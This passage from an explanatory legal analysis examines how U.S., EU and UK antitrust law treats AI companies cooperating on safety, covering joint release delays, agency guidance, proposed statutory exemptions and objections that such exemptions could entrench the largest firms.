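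Federal law does protect companies in two other situations. Rivals may jointly ask the government for a rule, and they may all obey a rule once it becomes mandatory. If Congress ordered developers to stop work on any model with a certain dangerous capability, a company that stopped would be complying with the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. The difficulty arises when the government favours a plan but leaves the companies to carry it out by agreement. The *Buist* plaintiffs say the alleged slowdown is such a case, since no agency compelled it.

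Approval from the Justice Department would remove the worst threat, criminal prosecution, for as long as the approval lasted, because only the department can bring criminal antitrust cases. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The waiver Amodei wanted the government to issue would therefore need a basis in statute to protect the companies from those suits as well.

Officials can still make a lawful program easier to defend by attending the meetings, setting the agenda and keeping a record. The companies can then show that they discussed dangerous capabilities and not prices or launch dates. The accord's December deadlines carry little antitrust risk in any case, because they leave each company free to decide when to release its models.

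### Existing law, new guidance or an exemption

Some experts think the law needs no change. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of November 2026, one contributor thought a standards organisation could deal with safety within existing antitrust rules, but conceded that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation. Another opposed an exemption, arguing that the government should regulate AI directly. The lower-risk designs described above also suggest that current law allows a good deal of cooperation.

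But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as the chance of losing it. Even a company that expects to win may face years of litigation, with triple damages if it loses. As Felstead argues, that prospect can discourage companies from cooperating on safety even where a court would eventually have approved the cooperation.

The most common answer in the Chamber's survey was that the agencies should issue guidance but Congress should not create an exemption. Several contributors favoured business review letters, which could approve a particular testing program and set limits on it. One noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated law. That flexibility is also a weakness, as the agencies showed when they withdrew their general guidelines in 2024. One supporter of guidance wished they had more confidence in today's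 antitrust agencies, and another stressed that the agencies would have to reply promptly.

Agency guidance would suit testing and reporting best, because companies mainly need to know the legal limits. It could do less for a joint pause, because even if agencies explained when they would analyse a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends, a judge hearing a private suit could still apply the per se rule.

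Felstead therefore also proposes amending two federal statutes. One amendment would extend the 2015 law on cyber threats to clearly cover information about the dangers of advanced AI models. This would protect a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability, but not an agreement to stop selling. The other would change the joint research law, which now excludes restrictions on output, to permit those with a demonstrable link to reducing risk. A qualifying pause would need a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability, and a transparent process with a time limit and a review. The companies in the release-delay example might then be able to wait six weeks together, but not indefinitely.

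For the second change, Congress would have to state explicitly that a qualifying safety pause is lawful. Otherwise, the companies could still lose if a court applying the rule of reason refused to count safety as a benefit.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff were involved in the effort. According to the *Buist* plaintiffs, Congress had not enacted any such exemption when they sued in September.

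Opponents fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. Gomez, from a smaller competitor, expressed the same worry in complaining that the leading laboratories were forming a cartel.

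Past cases give this objection some support. Hydrolevel and the plastic tubing company both used antitrust law against established firms that had manipulated a safety standard. A broad exemption could leave an AI start-up in the same position with no remedy. A narrow exemption could reduce this danger if it excluded boycotts, as the insurance exemption does, required open access to the tests, and had an expiry date.

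Of these arrangements, the mutual promise to delay releases has the strongest case for legislation, because guidance can't make it legally safe and its value depends on the companies' commitment. But if Congress is willing to act, a mandatory rule would do more than an antitrust exemption. An exemption would let willing companies wait together, but a rival that refused to join could take their customers. A mandatory rule would bind that rival too, at least in the United States. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

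### European and British rules

A consortium would also have to comply with competition law wherever else its members sell. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, except those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The EU's 2023 regulation on joint research recognises that cooperation can bring better products to market sooner, as Felstead notes. But it automatically exempts competitors only up to a combined market share of 25 per cent, which the leading AI companies together would probably exceed, and the exemption does not cover most limits on output or sales. Open, voluntary standards have a better chance of approval than a joint delay, and the European Commission's AdBlue decision shows that companies can break competition law by using technical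 meetings to avoid competing. Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban and exception. It also lets ministers exclude agreements for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did for supermarkets during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI companies could ask for such an order, but it would protect them only under British law.
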